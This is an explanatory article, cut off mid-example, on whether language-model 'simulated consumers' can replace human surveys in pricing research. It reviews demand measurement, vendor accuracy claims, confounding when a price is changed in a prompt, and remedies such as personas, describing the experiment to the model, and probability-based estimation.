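# Simulated consumers: can language models stand in for human demand in pricing and product research?

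## What a simulated consumer is and what it is meant to replace

A simulated consumer is a language model that answers questions, or acts, as a shopper would. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The instruction can be as short as "You are in a supermarket. This toothpaste costs $4. Would you buy it?" Companies and researchers put such questions to a model hundreds or thousands of times and treat the tally like the results of a survey of people. They use it to choose among product ideas, set prices and forecast sales. Vendors often call a simulated consumer a "synthetic respondent" or "synthetic customer", and a group of them a "synthetic panel".

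How much a firm should trust the tally depends on what it wants to know. Firms had several ways to study demand long before language models existed.

### Measuring demand with people

Suppose ten shoppers look at a new insulated water bottle. Each has a highest price at which they would still buy it, their willingness to pay. For these ten it is $30, $26, $24, $22, $20, $18, $16, $14, $12 and $8. At $20 the five shoppers with the highest figures buy. The share who would buy at each price makes up the demand curve. If a bottle costs the seller $6 to make, the best price is $18:

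| Price | Buyers out of ten | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | 8 | $112 | $64 |
| $16 | 7 | $112 | $70 |
| $18 | 6 | $108 | $72 |
| $20 | 5 | $100 | $70 |
| $22 | 4 | $88 | $64 |

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people buy for a one percent change in price. Raising the price 10%, from $20 to $22, cuts the number of buyers 20%, from five to four, so the elasticity there is −2.

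Sellers never see those ten numbers. The cheapest substitute is a purchase-intent survey, in which people read a product description and rate how likely they are to buy the product, usually from 1 to 5. The ratings help a firm compare product ideas but don't give a dollar value for any of them.

Conjoint analysis is a survey method for estimating how much buyers would pay for each feature of a product. The marketing professor Paul Green developed it at the Wharton School out of work in mathematical psychology. Respondents see sets of products whose features and prices vary, and pick one from each set. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature and each extra dollar affects the choice. If insulation adds 0.6 to a bottle's score in the model and each extra dollar subtracts 0.1, insulation is worth $6 to the average respondent.

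Neither method makes anyone pay, but an auction with binding bids can. In the version that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964, a shopper writes down a bid and a random draw sets a price. If her bid is higher than the price, she buys at the drawn price; if it is lower, she doesn't buy. Her bid determines whether she buys but not the price, so she gains nothing by bidding more or less than the product is worth to her. If she values a bottle at $20, bidding $25 could leave her paying $23 for it, and bidding $15 could make her miss the chance to buy it at $17.

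Surveys and conjoint studies collect stated preference, which is what people say they would choose, while purchase records show revealed preference, which is what people chose when spending their own money. But the records cover only products that a shop sold at prices it charged, and shops change prices for reasons that also affect demand, such as a holiday or a rival's sale. A live test avoids the second problem by giving randomly chosen customers a different price or page, so that any difference in buying comes from the change. However, live tests use real customers, who talk to each other. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, published in September 2026, a pricing experiment by the AI company Anthropic on its coding tool went viral, and the backlash from developers forced the company to back down.

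What people say they would pay often differs from what they do pay, a gap known as hypothetical bias. In 2020 a meta-analysis by Schmidt and Bijmolt, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 115 estimates of this bias from 77 studies. According to Marketing Center's summary, *Quick but not dirty*, indirect methods, which infer a price from choices as conjoint analysis does, overestimated real valuations by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. Marketing researchers had generally assumed that indirect methods were more accurate. The best-known commercial claims for simulated consumers rest on agreement with conjoint studies, and a simulation that matched such a study perfectly would also reproduce its overestimate.

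### Building one

The simplest way to simulate consumers is to prompt a language model with a product, a price and a question, but no description of who is answering. Every simulated shopper is then the same, and answers differ only because the model's word choice is partly random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature.

A persona, a description of a person placed before the question, makes the answers vary by type of buyer. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) used a survey question that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in 1986. It asked whether it is fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of the human respondents called it unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 under six political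 identities, from socialist to libertarian, and with four new prices from $16 to $100. They collected 100 answers for each combination, 2,400 in all. The left-leaning personas condemned the rise to $20 every time, the conservative and libertarian ones were more tolerant, and larger increases drew harsher judgments. But in about half the combinations, all 100 answers were identical. A hundred real people rarely agree like that, and the lack of variation matters a good deal for pricing.

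A digital twin simulates one real person instead of a type of consumer. The builder gathers what that person has said or done, such as survey answers, interview transcripts or purchases, and gives it to the model before asking the question. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University, compared a bare prompt, a persona made of 14 demographic facts and a full twin given one participant's answers to more than 500 questions. It found that the extra information improved accuracy only slightly.

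In that study, all the personal information was in the prompt, and the model itself was unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on chosen examples, such as several thousand old survey questions with the answers people gave, until its replies move closer to theirs. This requires existing human answers, and what the model learns from shampoo surveys may not carry over to car insurance.

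A simulated consumer can also shop instead of answering questions. Software shows the model a page from a web shop, and the model replies with an action, such as searching, opening a product, adding it to the basket or leaving. The software carries out the action and returns the next page, and this repeats until the model buys something or leaves. A firm can then change the layout or the price and compare what the model puts in its basket.

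To estimate a demand curve, the researcher poses the choice many times at each price and calculates the share of simulated consumers who buy. This last step is much the same however the simulated consumers are built.

An AI agent that shops on someone's behalf should find the best deal, but a simulated consumer should make the mistakes its human counterpart would make, such as overpaying out of habit or overlooking a discount. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily better at simulating a customer. Horton and colleagues asked five models to put a cash value on simple lotteries, a task in which people's answers reliably differ from the mathematical average. The answers of two older and weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Haiku 3, differed from it much as people's do. The three stronger models mostly gave the correct average, and showed the human pattern most clearly when the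 persona was "very bad at math". Peng and colleagues also list excessive rationality among the distortions of their twins.

### From *Homo silicus* to a market

John Horton, an economist at MIT, made the general proposal in a first draft in 2023, with experiments on versions of GPT-3. Economists often reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person. They give this person resources, preferences and information, then deduce how the person would behave. Horton and colleagues suggest treating a language model as *Homo silicus*, by giving it the same things in words and running it to see what it does.

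Horton and colleagues describe two ways a language model could learn about shoppers from text. The training data include most published social science, so a model can absorb findings such as loss aversion directly. The data also include a great deal of text in which people buy, haggle, review and complain. Training teaches a model to assign accurate probabilities to what comes next in such text, and later training teaches it to follow instructions, which lets it respond as an assigned persona.

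The main weakness is that a model trained on the snow-shovel study may simply repeat it. To check, Horton and colleagues translated the question into ten languages, had GPT-4 rewrite it ten times around other goods (such as a bakery raising the price of bread before a holiday), and had it write ten more versions meant to draw different answers. The pattern held in every version, so the model is unlikely to be just recalling one vignette. The tests are weaker evidence against the possibility that it is reproducing a stereotype of what socialists and libertarians think about price rises, since a stereotype would produce the same pattern whatever the goods or language.

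Another of their experiments shows that one sentence in a prompt can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. Acting as an employer hiring a dishwasher, 43 models chose between an experienced and an inexperienced applicant. With a minimum wage in force, they hired at higher wages and favoured experience more, the same direction Horton had found in a field experiment with real employers. But the hired worker's pay rose by $1.31 an hour when the prompt left out the typical wage for the job and by $1.98 when it included one.

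Horton and colleagues compare simulation to economic theory. They see it as a way to explore and to pilot, and they expect its results to need confirmation from people. In minutes and for very little money, researchers can try out wordings, see which variables seem to matter and work out how many human subjects to recruit. The paper discloses that Horton advises Anthropic and that all three authors have a financial stake in Expected Parrot, whose site hosts the code for their simulations.

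Commercial claims go well beyond this. Aaru, which Cameron Fink, Ned Koh and John Kessler founded in March 2024, promises to replace parts of survey research with predictions made in minutes. Thomas (2025) reports in *Further Funding for Consumer Simulation Platform Aaru* that the consulting firm Accenture invested in the company in March 2025 and the advertising group Interpublic became a partner that August. A funding round followed in December at a headline valuation of up to $1 billion. That figure comes from unnamed insiders, and investors reportedly bought in at different valuations, some of them below the headline figure.

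Simile grew out of academic work by its founders, Joon Sung Park, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, who had built Smallville, a video-game town of 25 AI characters. In February, SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026) reported that the company had trained its model on interviews with hundreds of people, transaction logs and text from scientific journals, and named the pharmacy chain CVS Health and the telecom company Telstra as early customers. By the end of July, Simile had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). CVS had by then used 400,000 AI twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile puts its accuracy at 85–99%. Its *The Simulation Company* describes the firm's goal as a model that predicts human behaviour in any situation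 and at any scale.

Consultancies make similar claims. BCG says its synthetic panel, after some tuning of the outputs, predicted consumers' choices of a new beverage in a conjoint study with 92% accuracy. Bain says that twins running on Google's Gemini 3.0 reproduced about 90% of the key outcomes of an earlier conjoint study with 1,500 respondents for a consumer technology company, and that the twins' data excluded that study. Bain also reports that the retailer Target tries products and promotions on synthetic audiences before live testing, and that US Bank does the same with its messages to wealthy households.

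These are claims by firms that sell the service. Leaving the old study out of the inputs, as Bain did, is a real safeguard, but the percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. One common accuracy score is one minus the average gap between the simulated and human answers, with the gap measured as a share of the scale. Peng and colleagues found that random answers score 63% on it.

### The case for replacing people

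Advocates of simulated consumers point to problems with human surveys. According to MIT Sloan, Horton says response rates have plummeted, answers take too long and quality is declining. Bain adds that conjoint studies can cover only so many prices and features, so teams finish wishing they had tested more. It also says some groups, such as the finance chiefs of one industry, are too small to sample at all. Testing one more price or product with a model costs almost nothing.

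Op4G and Slice, two American companies that sold access to panels of survey respondents, are an extreme example of the quality problem. From 2014, conspirators inside the business paid recruits, known as "ants", small fees to pose as genuine respondents. They coached the ants on how to pass the screening questions, how long to spend on a survey and how to hide their location. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, in *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market Survey Conspiracy*, the two firms billed more than $10 million for tainted work up to the start of 2025, and in the later years fake data brought in about 90% of their revenue. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) reports that one journal retracted a study and that the psychologist David Victorson discarded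 a whole dataset and collected it again. His main findings held, with slightly different numbers, which suggests that even badly compromised panels can contain some useful information, although nobody could have known that without the second survey.

Ordinary survey panels have less dramatic problems, but they still collect bad data. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Justin Sulik, a researcher in Munich, estimates that 5% to 10% of responses are junk, depending on the platform. Most of the junk comes from careless or dishonest people. Leib Litman of the survey company CloudResearch and his colleagues studied suspicious respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who claimed to be American. When shown pictures of everyday objects, 96% of them used the Indian English names.

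Language models now answer online surveys too, though researchers dispute how many. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys without setting off the standard checks. A study paid for by the survey firm Prolific then found likely machine-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but in about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects, in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that Prolific has a stake in the answer and has not let outsiders examine its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) think he overstates the danger; one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. A separate team found that verified humans failed AI-detection tests about 2% of the time, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk.

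All this is a better argument for doubting cheap online panels than for using simulation, because simulation depends on the same panels. Survey answers are used to build many of the twins and for much of the fine-tuning, and they are usually the human benchmark for checking the results. BCG concedes that synthetic panels are also limited to attributes that human surveys have already covered, so a radically new product still has to be tested with people. BCG and Bain both advise clients to add simulated consumers to their existing research rather than replace it.

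### A ladder of claims

The claim that simulated consumers work can mean at least four things, each requiring more of the simulation than the last. The example of the ten shoppers and the water bottle shows why.

Ranking product ideas is the least demanding use of simulated consumers because only the order has to be right. If they overstate the appeal of every idea by a quarter, the best idea still ranks first. Testing whether they can rank ideas requires a set of product ideas that people have also rated, including both weak and strong ones.

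Estimating willingness to pay is harder, because exaggerating every figure by the same proportion now leads the seller to the wrong price. If each of the ten figures is a quarter too high, the most profitable price seems to be $22.50, with six buyers and a profit of $99. Only three of the real shoppers will pay that much, so the profit is $49.50, less than the $72 the seller would have made at $18. The evidence here has to be in dollar amounts, preferably ones people were obliged to pay, because survey answers may be exaggerated in the same way.

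To trace demand, simulated consumers must reproduce the spread of people's willingness to pay as well as the average. The ten shoppers' mean willingness to pay is $19. If ten simulated consumers all answer $19, their mean is exactly right, but a seller who relies on them and charges $19 will expect ten buyers and get five. The uniform answers in the snow-shovel experiment suggest that simulated consumers may vary too little. A test of whether they can trace demand compares the share of simulated consumers who would buy at each of several prices with the share of people who would.

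Predicting purchases is harder than predicting survey answers, because a shopper also has to come across the product, find it in stock and prefer it to the one beside it on the day. However closely a model matches survey answers, only live tests or purchase records that it could not have seen in training can show whether it predicts purchases.

Companies do not always keep these claims separate. BCG would use synthetic panels as the main method for low-risk work such as naming and early ideas, use them to support human research on packaging and product attributes, and rely on human testing for forecasts. Yet it also lists predicting whether real consumers will buy at a given price, which is a forecast, among the panels' uses. Bain's 90% figure is agreement with a conjoint study, which measures stated choices, so it does not show whether the method predicts purchases. Simile's ambition to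 predict behaviour in any situation is the strongest claim and the hardest to get evidence for.

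## Why changing the price in a prompt changes more than the price

There is good theoretical reason to expect simulated demand to resemble real demand, because a model could absorb people's preferences from its training text, as Horton and colleagues argue. Sun and Zhang (2026) suggest in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* that if a model gives "Pampers" a 60% probability when asked which diapers to buy, the figure could reflect the share of parents who prefer the brand, or how strongly a typical parent prefers it.

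Experiments outside pricing give some support. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) cites two sets of replications with language models. One reproduced about 75% of 156 experiments in psychology and management, and the other reproduced eight of nine classic experiments on how people manage operations such as inventory.

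Most writing about prices concerns prices that shops chose. A supermarket that charges $8 for a bag of coffee is usually in a different town, or a different year, from one that charges $5. For a model that has learned this, changing the price in a prompt also changes the implied town or year, so a pricing experiment won't isolate the effect of price.

### The shopper who did not exist before the prompt

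George Gui and Olivier Toubia, marketing researchers at Columbia University, argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2025) that changing the price in a prompt also changes the simulated shopper. In an ordinary experiment, the shoppers exist before the researcher picks a price. If the researcher shows $5 to a random half and $8 to the rest, the two groups have, on average, the same incomes and the same memory of what coffee cost last month. A simulated shopper has no income or memory until the model generates an answer, which it bases on the whole prompt, including the price. With $8 in the prompt instead of $5, the answer comes from a different imaginary shopper, who paid more last time and is in a shop where the other brands also cost more.

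Human subjects normally see one price and don't know that others see a different one. This practice, called blinding, keeps people from acting the way they think the researcher wants. Most researchers who simulate consumers have copied it, but Gui and Toubia argue that blinding causes the problem, because a blind prompt doesn't include the fact that somebody set the price at random.

The formal version is short. Let D be the price, Y the purchase and U everything else that affects the purchase, and suppose that Y = βD + U. The firm wants β, the effect of the price alone. What it can measure is the slope of Y against D, which is

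b = β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D).

In a randomised experiment, U is unrelated to D, so the second term is zero and the slope equals β. In a blind simulation, U may change with the price.

Suppose, for illustration, that the share of shoppers who buy a bag of coffee is 0.9, minus 0.10 for each dollar of its price, plus 0.08 for each dollar of the rival brand's price. With both brands at $5, 80% buy. If the firm raises its price to $8 while the rival stays at $5, 50% buy. If a language model responds as though the rival also costs $8, it will predict 74%. Its estimated slope will be −0.02 per dollar instead of the true −0.10. A firm relying on that estimate would expect to lose 6 buyers per 100 shoppers but would actually lose 30. If the rival's price added more than 0.10 per dollar, simulated demand would rise with the price.

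Each simulated answer can be believable, since a shopper who paid $7.50 last month may well buy at $8. The mistake only appears when someone compares the answers at the two prices. A 2026 paper on simulated participants in climate change experiments makes the general point in its title, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*.

Gui and Toubia also offer what they call an impossibility theorem. "Coffee costs $8. Would you buy it?" can be read as a question about what shoppers do when an experimenter sets the price to $8, or about what they do where the price happens to be $8. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, these are P(Y | do(D)) and P(Y | D). The two questions have different answers, but a model returns only one distribution of answers to a given prompt, so no model can get both right. Gui and Toubia conclude that better training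 data can't fully solve the problem.

The proof is sound, but it shows less than its name suggests. A model that always interpreted such a prompt as describing an experiment would serve every firm that wants to test prices, and would fail only the people who meant the other question. Finding out how models actually interpret the prompt requires testing them.

### Forty groceries at eleven prices

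Gui and Toubia picked a top-selling product from Walmart's website in each of 40 leading categories of packaged groceries. Normal prices in April 2024 ran from 88 cents for a can of cat food to $29.99 for a pack of ham. The researchers tested each product at 11 prices, from zero to twice its normal price in steps of 20% of that price, so a 12-pack of Coca-Cola that normally cost $8.26 was priced from $0 to $16.52. The model was the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini.

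In the first test, the model was given today's price for a product and had to fill in what the customer last paid for it, how many days it had left before expiring, and what a similar product from another brand cost. All three figures rose with the price. Setting a price today can't change what a shopper paid in the past, so the model was describing a different situation at each price.

Next they asked whether the shopper would buy, and collected 50 answers for each product at each price. For comparison, they ran a preregistered survey of 1,000 people recruited through Prolific to be representative of the US population, and dropped nine who failed attention checks. Each person saw all 40 products at random prices and said whether they would buy each one.

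As the price rose, the share of people who would buy fell, while the model's share rose at first and then fell, forming an inverted U. Gui and Toubia grant that the training data probably contain few examples of a free 12-pack, but the shape remained after they removed the zero price. The expiry dates may explain the initial rise, since shoppers might avoid very cheap food because they expect it to go off soon. A firm that believed this curve would expect some of its discounts to reduce sales.

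Hypothetical bias may have inflated the human answers, but an exaggerated demand curve still falls.

The problem also appears when something other than price changes, and in models newer and larger than the small ones from 2024. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested for it in six models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, with a method that needs no human data. They changed something in the prompt and then asked the simulated person about traits that the change couldn't affect. In one test they gave each model the age and sex of a real survey respondent, followed by a statement on immigration that stressed either border security or immigrants' contribution to the economy. They then asked for the person's race, citizenship and party, among other things. The answers shifted with the statement. They measure this shift as a distance between the two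 sets of answers. If 60% of simulated people call themselves Republicans after one statement and 40% after the other, and the rest are Democrats, the distance is 0.2.

Their algebra gives the same result as Gui and Toubia's. The measured effect is the true effect plus a selection bias, which can make the measured effect too large or too small. They suspect that more capable models drift more, because such models are better at inferring an unstated background from a hint. The evidence is mixed. In a test with film recommendations, the two smallest and oldest models hardly drifted, but in the immigration test one of those two drifted the most.

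The set-up of a simulation can also cause drift. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of methods in psychology, describes a study that simulated Chinese subjects in Chinese and American subjects in English. Any difference between the two groups could come from the culture or from the language of the prompt. A firm comparing simulated customers in two countries also has to choose whether to prompt for both groups in the same language.

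### Describing the shopper and the shop

Economists who can't run an experiment usually control for other factors that affect demand. The equivalent with a language model is to specify those factors in the prompt so that the model can't make them up. Gui and Toubia tried this in two steps.

GPT-4o mini first generated 500 shoppers for each product, with details such as age, income, occupation and household, before it saw any test price. Each persona then faced all 11 prices. The resulting demand curve was closer to the human one than the curve from the prompt without personas, but it was still wrong. A persona holds the shopper's characteristics constant but leaves other details, such as the prices of other brands and the date on the carton, free to change with the test price.

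So for Coca-Cola, Gui and Toubia also fixed the competing product's price, at $8.26. The demand curve became a step, because the simulated shoppers bought whenever Coca-Cola cost no more than its rival and stopped as soon as it cost more. Real shoppers differ in how much they care about the brand, and many never look at the rival's price. Psychologists call this kind of overemphasis on one detail focalism. People show it too. Respondents in conjoint studies give minor features too much weight when the survey displays them beside major ones. But in research with people, the analyst can control for a rival's price after the shoppers have decided, whereas in a simulation the control has to go into the prompt, where it affects the decision. Gui and Toubia note that varying the rival's price across personas would smooth the curve, but the curve would then describe a mixture of shops instead of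 the one the firm cares about.

An example in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) shows how easily a detail in the prompt becomes the reason for a decision. GPT-5-mini was prompted to act as a customer of the clothing chain H&M who typically pays between $18.98 and $22.93, and was asked about a pair of jeans at prices from $11.99 up. In its written explanation, a discount made a purchase more likely, and the jeans became less appealing as the price approached what the customer usually paid. A real customer may have no such range in mind.

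The choice of persona details also matters. Lin and colleagues added them in stages. Region, income, education and marital status, which personas usually include, made the drift in the immigration test worse in several models. The drift shrank once the researchers added religious habits and then answers to questions close to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. The equivalent in a pricing study might be how often the shopper buys the product and what she paid last time. Those details would keep the simulated shopper the same from one price to the next, but the Coca-Cola result suggests that they may then dominate her choices.

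### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to drop the blinding and describe the experiment to the model. To test the simplest form of this, they asked GPT-4o mini to act as an expert on consumer behaviour and gave it a description of the survey, including the 1,000 respondents, the random prices, the wording of the question and the list of 11 prices. The model then predicted the share of respondents who would buy at each price. Its predictions came closer to the human curve than the results of any other remedy they tried, though a gap remained.

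The predictions also depended on the range of prices listed in the prompt. Gui and Toubia described two experiments, one with prices up to the normal level and one with prices above it, and the predicted demand curve differed between them. The range shouldn't have mattered, because respondents saw only one price per product and never knew the range. Telling GPT-4o mini to disregard the range didn't solve the problem. Two of OpenAI's early reasoning models from September 2024, which work through a problem in text before they answer, were more consistent across ranges, o1-preview more so than o1-mini.

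In this form, the model forecasts the result of a survey instead of simulating consumers. The forecast may be useful, but it gives one number per price and no information about who buys.

Kong and colleagues kept the simulated shoppers but told each one about the experiment's design. They first gave the blind question to GPT-4o, a larger model than Gui and Toubia's, and had it reason step by step. The inverted U appeared again. In its written reasoning, the model treated a price of zero as a likely mistake and declined to buy. Then they added a short paragraph at the top of the prompt, saying that the study covered 40 products at 11 price levels from zero to twice the regular value. The model now accepted that a product could be free, and the share of buyers fell steadily from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to around 40% at the highest. Extra advice on how to think about the choice made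 no clear difference. Kong and colleagues also tested 2025 versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode and DeepSeek-R1, and report that describing the design was enough for this task.

This is encouraging, but their criterion was lenient. It required only that the simulated curve fall as the human one does, and the human curve in their comparison is an approximation from Gui and Toubia's published chart. A firm setting a price needs the right slope as well as the right direction. Researchers also blind human participants for a reason: saying that the study varies the price strongly hints that purchases should fall. Economics textbooks in a model's training data teach the same relationship, so a falling curve is weaker evidence of realistic behaviour after that hint than it would be without it.

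Another of Kong and colleagues' experiments shows how large a hint a model can need. In a game based on a 2016 study, some shoppers know whether a product is good. The rest know only how long they would wait for delivery, from which they can work out how many others have already bought. Even with the design spelled out, GPT-4o refused to buy whenever anyone was ahead of it, whereas some people did buy in that situation. It reproduced the human pattern only when instructed to treat what it could observe as a cue and update its beliefs, which is close to the theory the original experiment set out to test. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that a new experiment has no known result on which to base such an instruction, and suggest using pilot studies with people instead.

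Listing several prices in one prompt, as in the H&M example, does not disclose the design, because the model still isn't told who set the prices or why. Gui and Toubia also warn that answers given side by side may be artificially consistent. *Compared to What?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about any single wording, which is that even an edit that changes only one word of the text shifts several other things in how a model reads the prompt. One standard response in causal inference is to make the same change in many different ways and check that the effect is stable. For a price test, that could mean putting the price on a shelf label, in an advertisement and in a friend's recommendation.

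### What fine-tuning can and can't repair

If a firm has results from real price experiments, it can fine-tune the model on them. Gui and Toubia expect this to help, but less than it appears to if the training prompts are blind. Their example is an experiment that randomises the price of Coca-Cola while Pepsi stays at its usual price. After fine-tuning, the model may predict Coca-Cola purchases well at each price, but the firm already has those answers from the experiment. It wants to know what would happen if Pepsi's price changed, or if both prices did.

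A blind training example doesn't indicate that the price was randomised, so the model may learn the right numbers but misjudge the effect of price. In the coffee example, the experiment shows purchases falling by 10 points per dollar. Suppose the model still assumes, from its original training, that when one brand costs a dollar more, its rivals cost more too, which adds 8 points to the brand's purchases. It would then estimate the effect of the price itself at −18 points, nearly double the true effect, and use that estimate on the next question. Gui and Toubia advise stating in each training example which variables the experimenters randomised. Kong and colleagues add that human data are scarcest where simulation would be most useful.

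### More answers, same error

Because simulated answers are cheap, users may collect more of them when a result looks doubtful. This reduces noise, the chance difference between a limited sample of answers and the model's long-run average. It does not reduce bias, the gap between that average and what people do. In the coffee example, the model's long-run share at $8 was 74%, against 50% for real shoppers. An estimate from 50 answers has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With 10,000 answers the standard error is below half a point, but the estimate is still about 24 points too high. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) reports a systematic bias of this kind in the purchase predictions of digital twins, using data from a pricing experiment.

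Sun and Zhang's study of diapers shows how far researchers can reduce noise. They asked the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to choose Pampers, Huggies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents a diaper, while the price of Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. They ran 1,000 trials at each of the 16 prices.

The usual method records only which brand the model names, so an answer of "Pampers" counts as one vote for Pampers whether its probability was 51% or 99%. Sun and Zhang use the probabilities themselves, which keeps that difference. Before the model writes the deciding word, it computes a probability for every word it might write, and OpenAI's interface returns the highest of these. Sun and Zhang rescale the probabilities of the available options to add up to one and call the result "model belief", without taking a position on whether models believe anything.

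They prove that the average of these probabilities converges to the long-run share of choices, and that it varies less from run to run. The proof requires a temperature of 1, at which the model picks words in proportion to their probabilities. Lower temperatures exaggerate the share of the leading brand.

Sun and Zhang needed 93 runs per price to get within 10% of the model's long-run price sensitivity, with 95% confidence, when they counted choices, but only 5 when they used probabilities. Getting within 5% took 383 runs with counting and 16 with probabilities. With a single run per price, the average price coefficient was −8.75 with counting and −0.47 with probabilities, compared with a long-run value of −0.46. With GPT-5.2, using probabilities cut the number of runs about sixfold. This method may be harder to use with models that reason at length, since some interfaces return only the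 final answer.

All of these figures measure distance from GPT-4o's own behaviour, because Sun and Zhang explicitly treat the model's 16,000 choices as the ground truth. No parents took part, and the curve would be odd for real parents in some ways. The model never chose "neither", the option for anyone who preferred another brand, although some parents buy store brands. It almost always chose Pampers below 30 cents, the price of Huggies, much like the step in the Coca-Cola curve once the prompt included a rival's price. Its demand for Pampers also rose slightly at 35 and 40 cents, possibly because round numbers are more common in text.

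Small changes in the form of the answer moved the demand curve much further than noise would. When Sun and Zhang required a one-word reply, the curve became steeper. When they asked for the percentage chance of buying each brand, it became almost flat, with Pampers between 42% and 49% whether a diaper cost 25 cents or 40. The H&M prompt also asks for stated probabilities. GPT-4o produced three demand curves for the same diapers at the same prices. A firm could estimate each one precisely without learning which was closest to what parents would do.

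## Comparisons with concept tests and brand surveys

To learn which of a model's demand curves is most accurate, a researcher has to ask people the same question. Old surveys are a convenient source of these answers because companies already have them on file. Concept tests ask whether people would buy a product that may not exist yet, and brand surveys ask which brands they know, buy and would recommend.

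Peiyao Li and three colleagues used language models to build perceptual maps, charts that place brands close together when people see them as similar. The results agreed with human data 75–85% of the time, according to *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Participants in Some Future Market Research?* (2024), a press release from INFORMS, which publishes their journal. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon sampling". They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Study and compared the model's answers with theirs. Tigre and Souto, in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), report a correlation of 0.90–0.94 overall but only about 0.02 among political independents in 2020. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate its feelings towards 11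 social and political groups. The average ratings came close to those in the election study, but the relationships behind them, such as how a rating changes with age or party, often did not. Tigre and Souto report that 48% of the regression coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. A firm that sells to particular segments needs those relationships as well as the averages.

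### Fifty-seven personal-care products

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely shared comparison in product research. A Likert rating is an answer on a scale such as 1 to 5. Seven of the nine authors work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and two for Colgate-Palmolive, and both companies have a stake in the result. PyMC Labs presents the study as the foundation of its Synthetic Consumers Platform. Colgate-Palmolive already screens product ideas with what it calls "digital consumer twins", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI Focus Shifts to Innovation at Colgate-Palmolive*.

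The data were 57 concept tests of hypothetical personal-care products for the US market. Each test had its own panel of 150 to 400 people, for a total of 9,300. Participants looked at a slide with a description and often a picture of the product, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it. For each participant, the researchers created one simulated consumer with the same recorded demographics. The surveys usually recorded age, gender and location, and less often income. Only nine recorded ethnicity. The researchers showed the model the same slide and asked, "How likely are you to purchase the product?"

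The researchers used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced. They also tried newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, but kept the two that gave the most consistent responses.

When the researchers asked for a number directly, the models mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most people answered 4 or 5. Prompts that pushed the models towards the top of the scale made the spread of answers slightly more realistic, but made the models worse at telling good concepts from bad ones. So the researchers let the models answer in their own words, then converted each answer into a rating. In one version, called follow-up rating, a new instance of the same model read the answer and chose a number, guided by examples. The other version, semantic similarity rating, converts the answer without asking a language model for a judgment.

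### How semantic similarity rating works

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as a direction in space, the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the texts are, with 1 for lists that point the same way. Maier and colleagues wrote five anchor statements, one for each rating. *How Colgate Replaced a $50k Survey with 8 Prompts*, a newsletter post by hugobowne based on a talk by co-author Thomas Wiecki, gives the anchor for 1 as roughly "It's unlikely that I'd buy it" and the anchor for 4 as roughly "It's somewhat possible I'd buy it".

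Suppose a simulated consumer writes, "I might try it if it isn't too expensive." The software embeds this sentence and compares it with the five anchors. The similarities below are invented, but they fall within the range of 0.812 to 0.895 that *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) reports for a similar answer.

| Rating | Similarity to anchor | Minus the lowest | Probability |
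|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 10% |

The software subtracts the lowest similarity from all five and divides each remainder by their sum, here 0.20. The result is a probability for each rating, and the average rating is 3.4. In symbols, with s for the similarity to each anchor,

p(r) = (s_r − s_min) / Σ(s_k − s_min).

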